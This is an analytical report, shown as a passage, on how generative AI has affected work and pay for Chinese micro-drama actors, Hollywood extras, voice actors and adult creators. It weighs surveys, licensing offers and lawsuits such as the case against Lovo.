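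Hongguo's funding policy is therefore partly a way in which AI reduces actors' work. If the platform had cut live-action funding because its advertising income fell, that would explain the lost work without AI. If it moved the money because generated series cost a fraction as much, AI caused the loss through the funding decision. ByteDance has an interest in both the generator and the platform, and its internal budgets would show which reason mattered more.

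An oversupply of actors explains lower rates better than it explains lost work, because more competition for the same parts would push down fees without reducing the number of parts. In 2025, production companies signed large numbers of performers to secure them during the boom, and people without training joined the business. One leading company signed more than 200 performers and had released more than 100 by July 2026.

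Some companies replaced live-action work directly with AI. Xinmin Weekly (2026) reports that the actor Xu Peng made nearly ten micro-dramas between July 2025 and the New Year holiday, and that a company then told him it had two more for him. In March he learned that the company had cut more than half of its live-action projects and turned several of the scripts over to AI. An actor who uses the pseudonym A-Feng told 虎嗅 that his company had switched entirely to AI and ended the contracts of nearly 100 actors. Both companies kept producing but used fewer actors, which a fall in demand for micro-dramas wouldn't explain.

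The fall also varied with budget, as the AI explanation predicts. A producer interviewed in *AI要给微短剧“洗牌”？* (霍, 窦 and 杨, 2026), a *People's Daily* report, said that low-budget and expensive live-action series were surviving while mid-budget projects had stopped. She moved her own company to AI because a mid-budget series cost 500,000 to 600,000 yuan, while a competing AI series now cost less than 200,000. A general shortage of investment would probably have hurt the expensive series too.

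Actors can't win this work back by accepting lower pay, because their fees are a small part of the cost. A lead on 1,000 yuan a day costs 7,000 for a week's shoot, or about 1.3% of a 550,000-yuan budget. Even if the lead worked for free, the series would still cost 2.7 times as much as an AI version at 200,000. AI removes the whole shoot, including the sets, lights, crew and travel. One company that makes live-action series under Hongguo's guarantee already budgets only 10,000 to 20,000 yuan for the entire cast, according to Tang.

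A better test would compare genres and places. Zhang and colleagues at Peking University describe Hengdian as the centre for costume dramas and Zhengzhou, in central China, as the base for modern stories. Zhang Peng, a cultural researcher quoted by Jiang, thinks fantasy and time-travel stories are especially suited to AI because they need visual effects. If he is right, shoots of those genres should have fallen more than shoots of office romances, and shoots should have fallen more in Hengdian than in Zhengzhou. We would not expect either difference if a shortage of investment were the only cause. The comparison needs only monthly counts of shoots by genre, which the studio towns probably have.

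On present evidence, actors lost a large amount of live-action work to AI in 2026, especially mid-tier actors, and no other cause explains why some companies kept their scripts but dropped their casts. It is much less certain how much of the fall in day rates comes from AI, because the end of the boom and the surplus of actors would also have lowered them.

Some lost income has nothing to do with AI. Liu Yuzhan, the actor in the Tianjin report, shot nearly 100 scenes in two days for a promised 2,000 yuan, two months' rent in Hengdian. Almost five months after the series came out, nobody had paid him. He has also had far fewer roles since AI dramas spread, so his losses for 2026 include both the unpaid fee and work lost to AI, and a claim should list them separately.

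### Where the actors went

Nobody has counted where the displaced actors went, but reporters have found them doing many kinds of work. Liu delivers food and has sold fruit. Some have opened acting schools, sold goods on livestreams or gone home to wait. Others have moved into production, such as Du Guanru, who leads a team of nine that recently remade a live-action micro-drama with AI.

Theme parks are the best-documented destination for actors who leave screen work. Chen describes Luo Xinyuan, 21, who came to Hengdian to act in micro-dramas and since May has played a martial arts heroine for visitors at the studio's own park. She works nearly 13 hours a day in the peak season and feels more secure than when she was looking for her next shoot. Parks were hiring before AI became a problem, and one in Kaifeng increased its revenue from 80 million yuan in 2022 to 1.27 billion in 2025. Trained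 actors may therefore be moving into a growing trade. But Chen doesn't report what the parks pay, so it is unclear how much of the lost income these jobs replace.

The best-known stories can mislead. Xu Peng became one of the faces of the crisis when a hashtag about actors going home to sell vegetables spread in July. But he had started selling them in March 2025, nearly a year before Seedance 2.0, when he was between jobs and wanted to help his grandfather. The projects he lost are still evidence of displacement.

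Stars have benefited from the same changes. By the end of May 2026, micro-drama actors had signed more than 40 brand deals, compared with 24 in all of 2025, and leading actors were asking 400,000 to 600,000 yuan to appear in one brand's livestream. Fewer live-action series are in production, which makes the remaining famous actors scarcer. Stars' gains raise the average, so claims about the income of micro-drama actors as a group should use the median.

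### What a licence for a face pays

Some actors have tried to replace lost roles by licensing their faces for AI dramas. Producers can then generate a digital replica or build a new character from the actor's features. 华龙网's *500元起步！短剧演员片酬暴跌“卖脸”求生？* (2026) put the starting price at 500 yuan. Tang gives the prices below, compared here with a day rate of 1,000 yuan.

| What the buyer gets | Price | Days of acting it equals |
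|---|---|---|
| One actor's face for a year (an offer to Dai Zongqi) | 500 yuan | 0.5 |
| An unknown face for one project | 500–1,500 yuan | 0.5–1.5 |
| The face of a lower-tier actor or influencer for one project | 3,000–5,000 yuan | 3–5 |
| Fifty faces for one drama, with permanent rights | 10,000 yuan | 0.2 per face |

Dai, 33, an experienced actor under contract to a large production company, hadn't had a job for weeks when the offer came. She worked out that it paid a little over one yuan a day. At the other end of the market, the retired film star Joey Wang licensed her younger likeness to a video game company for three years, and Chinese media put the price at more than a million yuan.

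Whether an ordinary licence is worth signing depends on what the actor would otherwise have earned. An actor who loses a week's leading role at 1,000 yuan a day needs five to 14 single-project licences to earn the same. An actor with no prospect of a role gains 500 yuan. Liu, a casting agent in Shanghai, advises newcomers to sell and established actors to be careful, since they may lose real parts with each licence. He also expects prices to fall further once the market has enough faces.

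The bulk price of 200 yuan a face is the most worrying for actors as a group. It is a one-time licence fee, and the actor has no further claim on that drama. An unknown actor has almost no bargaining power, because a producer can use another unknown face or generate a synthetic one that belongs to nobody. When Dai asked to review the terms of a similar deal, the director refused to discuss them.

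### The decline in Los Angeles began earlier

In Los Angeles, most of the decline in filming came before AI could produce a usable actor. FilmLA, which handles the area's filming permits, counted 36,792 days of location shooting in 2022, 24,873 in 2023, 23,480 in 2024 and 19,694 in 2025. More than three-quarters of that fall had happened by the end of 2024. The county's motion picture industry also shrank from about 142,000 workers at the end of 2022 to about 100,000 two years later, according to federal labour data.

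Writers went on strike in May 2023 and actors in July, and production didn't restart fully until the actors settled in November. Streaming companies were also spending less after years of competing for subscribers. The television network FX counted about 600 American scripted series in 2022 and 516 in 2023. Producers also moved shoots to states and countries with larger tax incentives. OpenAI released its video generator Sora to the public only in December 2024, and its first version made short clips without sound.

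That timing rules out AI video as the main cause of the fall to 2024, but AI could be part of the reason production didn't recover in 2025 and 2026. The wildfires of January 2025 also disrupted filming, and other production centres offered lower costs. A study of whether AI took acting work in Los Angeles should use a baseline of 2024 or later and compare types of production that AI can imitate with types that it can't yet.

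### Replicas of extras and synthetic actors

American producers were scanning background actors before generative video became good enough to replace anyone. A background actor on the Disney series *WandaVision* told NPR in 2023 that the production had sent her and dozens of others to have their faces and bodies scanned. She didn't know whether the production had ever used her replica. During its strike that year, SAG-AFTRA accused the studios of wanting to scan background actors for one day's pay and use the scans forever. The studios denied it and said their proposal limited each replica to the production that had hired the actor. The contract that ended the strike set rules on consent and pay for replicas.

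Scanning an extra does not always lead a production to hire fewer people. Film-makers have filled stadiums and battlefields with computer-generated crowds for more than 20 years, including in *Gladiator* (2000) and the *Lord of the Rings* films. A replica in the back row of a stadium may therefore have replaced an older kind of digital figure, while one in a restaurant scene more probably replaced a person. To establish a loss, an extra needs call sheets that show how many people the production hired for comparable scenes before and after it began to use scans. At the union minimum of $231 a day, a production that would otherwise have hired 30 extras for ten days of shooting saves $69,300 in wages by reusing their scans.

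Synthetic performers have attracted more attention than replicas in Hollywood, mainly because of Particle6's character Tilly Norwood. When Norwood's creator announced that talent agents were interested, SAG-AFTRA quickly condemned the character, objecting that the software had been trained on real performers' work without paying them. That complaint is about training, and the publicity is not evidence that any producer has given Norwood a part that an actor would have played.

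The Chinese AI micro-drama *The Girl Who Was Laid Off*, a hit in the summer of 2026, shows that viewers can become attached to a synthetic performer. Its lead has more than 500,000 followers on Douyin. Yang, a former actress who now produces micro-dramas, told Tang that the success would be hard to repeat, because many other AI dramas look as good but get far less attention.

The next losses may come in advertising. China Daily's *Job concerns rise as AI-generated actors take roles* (2026) describes producers moving AI performers from micro-dramas into commercials, where producers can change a gesture or an expression by rewriting an instruction instead of refilming. The actor Li Xiaolong said jobs paying more than 1,000 yuan a day had become hard to find for people without a following. American actors replaced in commercials would lose later usage fees as well as the day's pay.

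### The forecast of 204,000 affected jobs

People in American debates about AI and entertainment still often cite a January 2024 forecast by CVL Economics, a consultancy. The firm surveyed 300 entertainment executives and managers for a group of organisations that included the Animation Guild. From their answers, it estimated that generative AI would adversely affect about 204,000 American entertainment jobs within three years, a period that is now almost over.

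The number is about three times the 67,500 acting jobs in the whole country, so it can't be mainly about actors. The managers expected AI to affect jobs such as sound editing and 3D modelling. "Affected" covered jobs that a company might merge or reorganise as well as those it might cut. The estimate rests on what managers expected to do at a time when many companies were announcing plans for AI. Nobody has since checked how many of those plans the companies carried out.

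The forecast that 204,000 jobs would be "affected" does not mean that 204,000 would be lost, and no data exist to test it because no official agency counts affected jobs. Los Angeles lost about 42,000 motion picture jobs between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, but that fall began before the forecast and had other causes. Makridis's national study of artists found no clear collapse in earnings up to 2024. Neither result measures affected jobs, so neither can confirm or refute the forecast.

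### What the British survey can show

The best British evidence on screen performers, the 2024 survey by Ehlinger and colleagues, is mainly useful as a baseline. Its income figures cover the tax year that ended in April 2023, before AI-generated actors were usable, so they can't reflect any losses to them. Respondents already felt that their fees were losing value, so anyone who later blames AI for the decline would need to show that the decline sped up.

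The survey's figure for unauthorised replicas, 8%, is also a rough baseline. It could be too low, because performers can report only the copies they have found, or too high, because those who had found one had more reason to answer the survey.

A second round of the survey could provide real evidence of AI's effect on income. The researchers could ask the same performers for their 2025/26 income, record zero for those who had stopped performing, and separate commercials and background work from leading roles. They could then compare income changes in the work most exposed to AI with changes in the rest. New performers, whom the first round mostly missed, would need a separate sample.

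### Why China's actors were hit first

Budgets explain much of the difference. A micro-drama producer makes many cheap series, hoping that one becomes a hit, and AI makes it possible to produce many more for the same money. An American television drama can cost millions of dollars an hour, so its producers risk far more if viewers reject an artificial lead. They can save money by generating crowds, backgrounds and minor characters while keeping the main cast. Hollywood's extras and day players are therefore more exposed than its stars.

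Length also matters, though less than it seems. A micro-drama can run for two hours in total, but its scenes are very short, with frequent cuts, which suits software that generates a few seconds at a time. A Chinese viewer quoted by Xinmin Weekly noticed that AI characters' faces changed between shots and that people jumped from one position to another. These faults are more tiresome in a long dramatic scene, but they are shrinking. In October 2026, the *Global Times* announced the cinema release of China's first fully AI-generated feature film to receive a permit.

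Audiences expect different things from AI micro-dramas and cinema films. Li, the Shanghai actor, thinks people who watch AI micro-dramas care mostly about the plot, so a performance only has to fit the story. Most of these series are free. Cinema audiences pay for a ticket, often to see a particular star. A star also brings publicity that a new synthetic character lacks. Famous micro-drama actors have kept their value for the same reason.

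American and British actors also have unions that can bargain over replicas and call strikes, while Chinese micro-drama actors have nothing comparable. Union minimums rule out pay as low as 300 yuan a day for a lead, but they protect only actors whom producers still hire, and they can't make a live shoot as cheap as a generated one. Unions have more influence over producers that need their members for other projects, as the large studios do. A new company that makes only AI dramas may not need union members at all.

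Companies in Los Angeles make live-action vertical dramas for phone apps such as ReelShort, in a business that closely resembles the Chinese one, with short episodes, small budgets and mostly unknown casts. Many actors took this work when film and television production slowed. If AI causes a measurable loss of screen acting work in the United States, it will probably show first in these dramas. A union or reporter could begin recording the number of shoots, day rates and cast sizes before that happens.

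## Voice performers

Voice performers faced convincing synthetic competitors before screen actors did. The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), an American non-profit that campaigns for people who work in narration, advertising, games and animation, regularly surveys performers about AI. The share of respondents who said they had lost work to it rose from 14% in early 2025 to 21% in early 2026. NAVA's leaders presented this finding at public panels in Washington in May 2026, so legislators and reporters are likely to come across it.

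### What the NAVA figures measure

NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2025) uses 1,305 survey responses collected from 5 to 21 February 2025, and the 2026 edition uses 1,379 collected from 22 January to 22 February 2026. In both years, NAVA found respondents through social media posts, Facebook groups for voice actors and its own contact list, which grew from about 3,000 names to about 4,000. It didn't record names, email addresses or IP addresses, which protects respondents but means NAVA can't follow the same people from year to year or easily tell whether someone answered twice.

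Sampling error can't explain the 7-point rise from 2025 to 2026. For a share p among n respondents, the error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives ±1.9 points in 2025 and ±2.1 points in 2026. The error on the rise is ±2.9 points. But this formula assumes a random sample, and NAVA's respondents chose whether to take part.

If voice actors who had lost work to AI were 1.6 times as likely to answer as those who hadn't, a true share of 14% would appear in the survey as 21%. More responses would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias. If the same imbalance existed in both years, the true share rose from about 9% to about 14%. The surveys are therefore better evidence that the share rose than of its size in either year, unless AI became a stronger reason to answer between them. That is possible, since NAVA was campaigning on AI and had added about 1,000 people to its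 list.

NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* for 2022 reports that its results barely changed between the 250th response and the 1,291st, and concludes from this that its sample was fairly representative. The results would also have been this stable if early and late respondents differed in the same way from the voice actors who never answered.

The survey may also miss some losses. NAVA counts people who "knowingly" lost work, and an actor rarely hears about a job that a client gave to software without holding an audition. People who have left the trade have probably left its Facebook groups too, so the survey may not have reached them.

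It is also unclear what period the 21% covers. BriefGlance's *Voices of Concern* (2026), a write-up of NAVA's announcement, says these actors lost work in the past year, but NAVA's own June 2026 release gives no period. If the question covers one year, the 14% and the 21% may be partly different people, and up to 35% could have lost work over the two years. If it covers a whole career, only about 7% are new cases. Anyone who relies on the figure should check the questionnaire for the period.

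NAVA's June 2026 release, *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs* (2026), is also inconsistent, with the older figure in its headline and 21% in its text. The headline repeats a line from NAVA's (2025) release for the same fundraising event a year earlier. The text calls the change "a six percent increase", but six is the difference in percentage points between 15 and 21. Measured from 14%, the rise is 7 points, or 50%.

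### How respondents knew, and how much they lost

NAVA lists three ways in which respondents found out, and some are much stronger evidence of displacement than others. Some respondents heard from the client that a faster and cheaper synthetic voice was replacing them, which is close to proof. Others found that a client's work stopped with little or no notice, and that client may have switched to AI, cut its budget or hired another person. Game companies had another reason to stop calling in early 2025, because SAG-AFTRA's game performers were on strike until that summer.

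The remaining respondents heard a synthetic version of their own voice somewhere, which shows that somebody copied them but not that they lost a booking. A union officer who wants a figure that is much harder to dispute could ask NAVA for the share who heard about a lost booking directly from the client, which would be lower than 21%.

The percentage also counts a narrator who lost one phone greeting the same as one who lost most of a year's income, and NAVA's June releases don't give the amounts lost. NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2024) does have a section on income in 2022 and 2023. If NAVA linked such answers to those about AI, it could compare the change in income among people who reported a loss with the change among people who didn't. This would give an estimate of income rather than a count of people, though the respondents would still be volunteers.

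### Evidence from other countries

*State of the Industry Report 2025* is a British survey by a website that finds voices for clients, and its respondents are performers who subscribe to the site. About 65% of respondents said their income had fallen (36% significantly and 29% slightly), nearly 25% said it had risen, and 10% reported no change. If "significantly" meant 30%, "slightly" meant 10%, and everyone had started from the same income, average income would have fallen by about 10%.

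Results were worse in the previous wave, which the site carried out in December 2024 and published as *State of the Industry Report 2024* (2025). Close to three-quarters of respondents reported a fall and only 13% a rise. Some of the improvement since then may come from people dropping out. About 7% of respondents in the earlier wave planned to leave or wind down their voice work, and those who left have little reason to keep subscribing.

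The report gives no sample size and has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of AI from other causes. Several respondents said AI was not the trade's only problem, and some asked whether there were now too many voice artists. The share who earn more than 95% of their income from voice work fell from about 40% to 30% in two years, which could reflect a shrinking market or an overcrowded one.

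Australian research mostly covers related occupations. *'I can't be friends with the machine'* (Whiting, 2025) reports interviews about automation in making video game music. Participants feared for their job security, although more than half said automation left more time for creative work. Whiting also notes that the Australian games industry was contracting and laying people off, which would reduce voice work even without AI. The Australian Association of Voice Actors tells respondents to its questionnaire, *Voice Actors & AI* (2026), that it will use their answers to inform the government, which gives people who want the government to act an extra reason to reply.

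Voice actors in China report unauthorised cloning and lost contracts, and struggle to gather enough evidence to sue, according to OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Causes Economic Harm to Chinese Voice Actors* (2026). This is an entry in a database of AI incidents that software compiles from news reports. The entry shows that such cases exist, but not how many there are.

### Which kinds of voice work AI has replaced

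AI seems to have replaced voice performers in simple jobs first. Many newcomers now find work through online casting sites, and Aftermath's *It's Just Not Impressive If A Robot Is Doing It*, a set of interviews from August 2025, reports that AI has taken over many of the entry-level jobs there, such as training videos, phone systems and local commercials. This is easy to understand, because people don't usually choose a training video for its narrator. The evidence is still mostly testimony, but the casting sites could provide better evidence because they know how many jobs clients post in each category. If posts for training videos fell sharply once good synthetic voices went on sale, and posts for character roles did not, AI would be the most likely explanation.

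Audiobooks are harder to judge because many synthetic narrations replace nobody. An author who expects to sell a hundred copies of a self-published book would not have paid a narrator $2,500. The number of synthetic audiobooks therefore overstates the lost work, as the number of AI micro-dramas does. Counting the titles that established publishers have moved from human narrators to software would be more useful. Narrators' best-known complaints at present concern training. In August 2026, Google and Meta asked federal judges to dismiss claims by book narrators and others who allege that the companies used their recordings to develop voice technology, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). The narrators could win without showing that they had lost any commissions.

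Whether AI dubbing takes work from actors depends on whether they would otherwise have been hired. When Amazon announced a test of AI-aided dubbing in March 2025, it said it would use the technology on 12 licensed films and series that had no dub. If nobody would have paid to dub them, the test took no work from dubbing actors. But a distributor that switched a regularly dubbed series to AI would displace a whole cast in each language.

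Screen productions also re-record dialogue in the original language after filming, which the industry calls ADR. Carin Gilfry, a voice actor and NAVA's vice-president, told Aftermath that actors who sign on to the union's film and television contract already accept synthetic ADR, provided it doesn't change their performance too much. Each use can take a session away from the original actor, or from a stand-in who would have imitated them.

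Large advertising campaigns pay the most, and much of the money comes from renewals. The voice actor Michael Scott told Aftermath that a client who likes a Christmas commercial may run it again each year for a slightly higher fee. He fears that clients will keep a replica of an actor's voice and generate what they need without renewing, though he did not say this had happened to him.

Voice actors in games and animation are paid by the session, typically $950 for four hours in games and $1,100 in animation. Cissy Jones, who has won a BAFTA for her game work, expects main characters to stay human and many background characters to become synthetic. She also said producers had praised AI because it meant they didn't have to call actors back for pick-ups. If she and the producers are right, a game could keep its famous actors while minor roles and repeat sessions disappear.

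### Soundalike work

Soundalike actors, also called voice-match actors, imitate famous performers. Producers hire them when the star is unavailable or too expensive. According to Jones, Mick Wingert voices the panda Po in the television versions of *Kung Fu Panda* for the union minimum, because the producers can't afford Jack Black for a whole series. Software that copies a star's voice competes directly with this work.

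Jones told Aftermath that she used to get 10 to 15 auditions a week to imitate stars in film trailers and now might get three a year. That is a fall of more than 99%, though it counts auditions rather than paid jobs. She had also parted from a manager with good contacts at trailer companies, but she said the auditions had dried up before then. Other soundalike actors said their work was already shrinking before AI. AI probably made the decline worse, but one actor's recollection can't show how much.

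In the clearest individual case, Epic Games used AI to recreate James Earl Jones's voice as Darth Vader. He had signed over the rights before his death. Cissy Jones said a company might once have hired a soundalike for the part. Rules that require a star's permission don't protect an actor who loses that job, because nobody copied that actor's voice.

Soundalike actors also record scratch tracks, temporary voice-overs that editors use until they have the final recording. Gilfry told Aftermath that every session she had done in the previous two months had used an AI scratch track, and that producers now ask actors to match its timing. Her account is better evidence than a general impression because she kept a record, but it covers only one performer's clients.

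A scratch track can also lead to better work. Scott read a whole script as scratch for the animated series *Young Love*, imitating the musician Kid Cudi. The producers liked it enough to give him a role, and he eventually played ten characters. If, to use invented numbers, a scratch session pays $300 and one in twenty leads to a role worth $10,000, the session is worth $800 on average, so an actor who claims only the lost fee leaves out more than half of the loss.

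### What a one-time licence is worth

According to BriefGlance, nearly a third of voice actors in NAVA's survey said someone had asked to license their voice for AI, often for a one-time fee. Whether such an offer is good for the actor depends on what the client would do if the actor refused.

Suppose a client books a performer for $6,000 of work a year, or $500 a month, and offers a single payment of $2,000 for the right to generate the voice from then on. If the client would otherwise have kept booking, the fee covers four months of lost work, and the performer is $4,000 worse off after a year and $16,000 worse off after three. If the client was about to switch to another synthetic voice anyway, the performer gains $2,000 by signing.

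A performer rarely knows whether the client would keep booking them after a refusal, and a client that knows it wouldn't switch has an incentive to suggest that it might. But the performer can work out how likely continued bookings must be for refusing to earn more. Over one year, refusing is better if the chance is more than one in three, since a third of $6,000 is $2,000. Over three years, a chance of more than one in nine is enough.

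When many performers could do the same job, licensing one voice can cost them far more as a group than the license pays. If 50 narrators with similar voices each have one client worth $6,000 a year, together they earn $300,000 a year. A company needs to license only one of their voices to serve all 50 clients. If one narrator accepts $2,000 and every client switches, the group loses $300,000 a year in exchange for a single payment of $2,000.

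Each narrator may still be right to sign. A refusal saves the bookings only if the other 49 also refuse. Even if each is 95% likely to refuse, the chance that all 49 do is about 8% (0.95 to the power of 49), so refusing is worth about $490 on average in the first year and less than $1,500 over three years, compared with $2,000 for signing. A narrator who was certain that all the others would refuse should refuse too, so the problem is as much that narrators can't be sure of one another as that they are greedy. Larger fees make this problem worse. At $80,000, the sum in the listing that 404 Media found, a narrator would gain by signing even if everyone else had promised not to.

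In practice the group is larger than 50 and includes people who have never worked as narrators, since a company can record anyone with a pleasant voice. By refusing, professionals would raise the company's costs only if clients could hear the difference.

### What synthetic voices have paid

Most public figures on voice licensing are offers rather than earnings. The $80,000 listing works out at about $4,200 for each of its 19 hours, but that is an advertised maximum and doesn't show what anyone received. NAVA's 2026 survey asked people with an authorised synthetic voice roughly how much it had made in 2025. Their answers are better evidence than advertisements because they include voices that earned nothing.

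Performers seem to have become more sceptical of voice cloning. The British report for 2025 found that the share interested in cloning as easy passive income fell from about 10% to 3% in a year, while the share who wanted nothing to do with it rose from 13% to 28%. Another 38% would consider it with proper controls. The report attributes the change partly to the limited income on offer. In NAVA's 2025 survey, 60% said they would be open to a synthetic version of their voice if it were made ethically.

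Some companies pay performers for each use. Cissy Jones co-founded and runs one of them, Ethovox. Gilfry told Aftermath that the performer records a session, Ethovox builds a replica for a single project, and the client pays a generation fee that goes to the performer. To replace the $6,000 client in the example above, those fees would have to average $500 a month. Aftermath doesn't report what any performer has earned this way, and Jones has a commercial interest in the model.

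### Lehrman and Sage against Lovo

The fees at issue in the lawsuit by Paul Skye Lehrman and Linnea Sage were far smaller. According to *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025), a law professor's commentary on the case, Lovo paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400 for recordings made through the freelance site Fiverr. A Lovo employee allegedly told Lehrman that his were for internal, academic research. Sage says a Lovo principal told her that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements that nobody outside the company would hear. They allege that Lovo then sold clones of their voices to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman", and that Lehrman's clone was the default voice.

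In July 2025 Judge Paul Oetken, in New York, decided which of the actors' claims could go forward. To do so, he assumed their account was true, so the ruling doesn't establish what happened. *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami, 2025) explains his reasoning on each claim.

| Claim | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Lovo broke its promises about how it would use the recordings | Went forward |
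| Lovo used the actors' voices commercially without permission (New York law) | Went forward |
| Lovo misled its customers about its rights to the voices (New York law) | Went forward |
| Lovo played Sage's actual recording in its marketing (copyright) | Went forward |
| Lovo trained its software on the recordings (copyright) | Dismissed, with permission to add detail |
| The cloned voices themselves infringe copyright | Dismissed |
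| False endorsement and false advertising (federal trademark law) | Dismissed |

BBC's *Federal judge says voice-over artists' AI lawsuit can move forward* wrongly listed the training claim among those that would proceed. The judge had dismissed it because the complaint didn't explain how training worked or which rights it infringed. The actors filed a new version of the complaint three weeks later, and Lovo asked him to dismiss the claim again.

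Under federal advertising law, the judge held that the actors had lost customers because Lovo's product was cheaper and more accessible, which the law doesn't forbid. But under New York's consumer law, he accepted lost sales as an injury, because Lovo could take those customers only by claiming that they could legally use the voices. A performer who loses work to a lawfully made synthetic voice couldn't make that argument.

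The case against Lovo stopped before anyone proved a lost sale, because the company filed for bankruptcy on 27 May 2026. It filed under Chapter 7, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy* (2026) quotes the judge's order, which suspends all deadlines until further notice and postpones a hearing set for 16 June.

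Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The liabilities figure can include little or nothing for what the actors might win. If the whole difference went to the actors, they would get about $227,000 before the trustee's costs. Lehrman and Sage also sued on behalf of other voice actors. If 500 people shared the money, each would get about $450.

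David Greene, a former host at the American broadcaster NPR, is also suing Google over a voice in its NotebookLM software, and a California judge has refused to throw out the claims (Coats 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). The Lovo case may still provide more useful evidence about displacement. The deadline for exchanging evidence in that case passed on 5 May, three weeks before the bankruptcy. If the two sides exchanged Lovo's customer records, those could show how often subscribers used the cloned voices and for what kinds of work.

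## Adult performers

In autumn 2025, adult creators were much less likely than a year earlier to say their income was rising, and more likely to say it was falling. Those whose income had fallen blamed age-verification laws, banks and social media companies, and the published results contain nothing about competition from AI. Attributing the fall to AI would require separating any effect it had from several other causes that affected the trade at the same time.

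### From studio scenes to direct sales

Adult performers once worked mainly for studios, which paid them by the scene and kept the recordings. They increasingly sell their work directly to customers, through subscription sites such as OnlyFans and live sites such as Chaturbate, where viewers can watch for free and tip. Even well-known performers in the studio system usually earn only part of their income from professional shoots, according to *Pornographic aura, AI and the value of authenticity* (Easterbrook-Smith, 2025).

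American laws against online sex trafficking also pushed performers towards these platforms, because many of the sites they had been using shut down. *Readout* (2025), notes by the British communications regulator Ofcom on an Oxford study of four platforms, describes pay on them as unstable, partly because platforms suspend accounts and payment companies cut performers off. A creator whose income drops to zero within a week is more likely to have lost an account than to have lost customers to AI, so the account's history is the first thing to check.

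Easterbrook-Smith expects generated content to compete most directly with standardised studio scenes. Generators tend to produce the most typical version of what the user asks for, and many studio scenes already repeat the same set, camera angles and order of events. On this view, performers' direct sales to subscribers should suffer least. Subscribers could watch pornography for free, so they are probably paying for contact with a particular person, whose time is limited.

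### The fall in income in 2025

The main evidence on income comes from *How Age-Verification Laws Are Cutting Into Creator Income* by SWR Data, a research firm that studies the adult industry. The firm surveyed more than 500 creators in autumn 2025. The table compares their answers with those from 2024.

| Income compared with a year before | 2024 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 38% | 45.2% |
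| About the same | 22% | 26% |
| Higher | 40% | 29% |

If each survey had 400 to 500 randomly chosen respondents, chance alone could produce a difference of about 6 points between the years. The rise in "lower" answers is only just larger than that, but the 11-point fall in "higher" answers is much larger. Neither sample was random, and SWR Data says its respondents lean towards the United States and Britain. Answers to another question hardly changed between surveys, with about 63% of creators saying earning money had become harder in the past year.

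SWR Data's income bands give a rough idea of the size of the decline. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of creators earning more than $10,000 a month fell from 19.1% to 13.9%, and the share earning $5,000 or less rose from 62% to 69.3%. But the surveys may not have reached the same people. Newcomers earn much less than experienced creators, so the bands would also shift downwards if the later survey included more newcomers.

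The firm concludes that smaller creators suffered most, because 50% of those earning $5,000 or less a month reported a fall in income, compared with 29.6% of those earning $10,000 or more. But the firm grouped creators by their current income, so someone who dropped from $6,000 a month to $4,000 counts as a small creator whose income fell. This raises the share of small creators reporting a fall. Grouping creators by what they earned the year before would avoid this problem.

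### What the creators blamed

Among creators whose income had fallen, 78% said campaigns against pornography had hurt their revenue, 74% had experienced more censorship on social media and 61% faced more limits on what they could sell. In the same group, 54% also said fans had trouble reaching their content, and 25% had seen more piracy. They also complained of banking restrictions.

SWR Data groups these problems under the campaigners' phrase "War on Porn" and reports that 98% of creators with falling income had experienced at least one. That figure is hard to interpret without the share among creators whose income rose, because if that share were also 98%, the problems wouldn't explain why some creators lost income and others gained.

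SWR Data does not list AI among the causes it gives, and it reports no question about whether customers had moved to AI-generated content. Losses to AI could have been recorded under another answer, such as piracy, or not recorded at all. The survey therefore can't show whether AI reduced performers' income.

The evidence of lost income is stronger for age-verification laws than for AI. Britain and nearly half of American states now require visitors to adult sites to prove their age with an identity document or a face scan. SWR Data estimates that traffic has fallen by 80–95% where such laws have taken effect. Sales may have fallen less, because some visitors hide their location and others would never have paid. One performer, Siri Dahl, estimated that the laws had cut her revenue by 30%.

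The most useful finding is that creators who depended on American and British customers were more likely to report that fans couldn't reach their content. AI is available almost everywhere, so it is unlikely to have caused this pattern.

Comparing services is less useful for separating the effects of AI from those of age checks. Creators who relied on subscriptions, clips or paid messages reported more trouble with access than live streamers, who were also the least likely to report a fall in income. SWR Data suggests that live sites have enough traffic of their own to offset some of the losses. But live shows are also hard to generate convincingly, so AI, like age checks, would be expected to hurt live streamers less.

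### Competition from other sellers

Creators could also earn less because more people are selling. SWR Data doubts this, citing the financial accounts of Fenix International, which owns OnlyFans. In the year to November 2024, customer accounts grew by 24% and creator accounts by 13%, raising the number of customers per creator from 74 to 81.

The number of customer accounts is a weak measure of demand because many account holders pay nothing. Fans' payments on OnlyFans grew by only about 9% that year, to roughly $7.2 billion, while the number of creator accounts grew by 13%, so payments per creator account fell by 3 or 4%. The financial statements for that year end just as the period covered by the 2025 survey begins. The next year's statements, to November 2025, closely match the survey period, and payments per creator account would be the first figure to check in them.

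People from other occupations are turning to adult content. Ehrenkranz (2026), in *Laid Off*, interviewed a former technical writer in California who had made adult content with his wife for years and came to depend on it more after he lost his job. Shmilovitz's *$75,000 in 75 minutes* (2026) reports that Drea de Matteo says OnlyFans saved her home, and that Shannon Elizabeth, Jesse Cave and other former stars say it now pays them far more than acting. Small creators must compete with these celebrities for attention. Ami Gan, a former OnlyFans chief executive, has co-founded Vylit, a platform that promises to help smaller creators find paying subscribers, according to IBTimes UK's *Ex-OnlyFans CEO Launches Rival 18+ Platform* (2026). She has a commercial interest in saying they need that help, but it is hard to see why anyone would build such a platform if small creators found subscribers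 easily.

### Why one average is 45 times another

Claims about lost income need a baseline, and the two most quoted figures for adult creators are far apart. Mashable's *What's the average porn creator's salary?* (2026) reports that SWR Data's 2025 survey put average earnings from adult work at about $58,700 a year, while a calculation from OnlyFans' numbers in 2024 gave $1,300.

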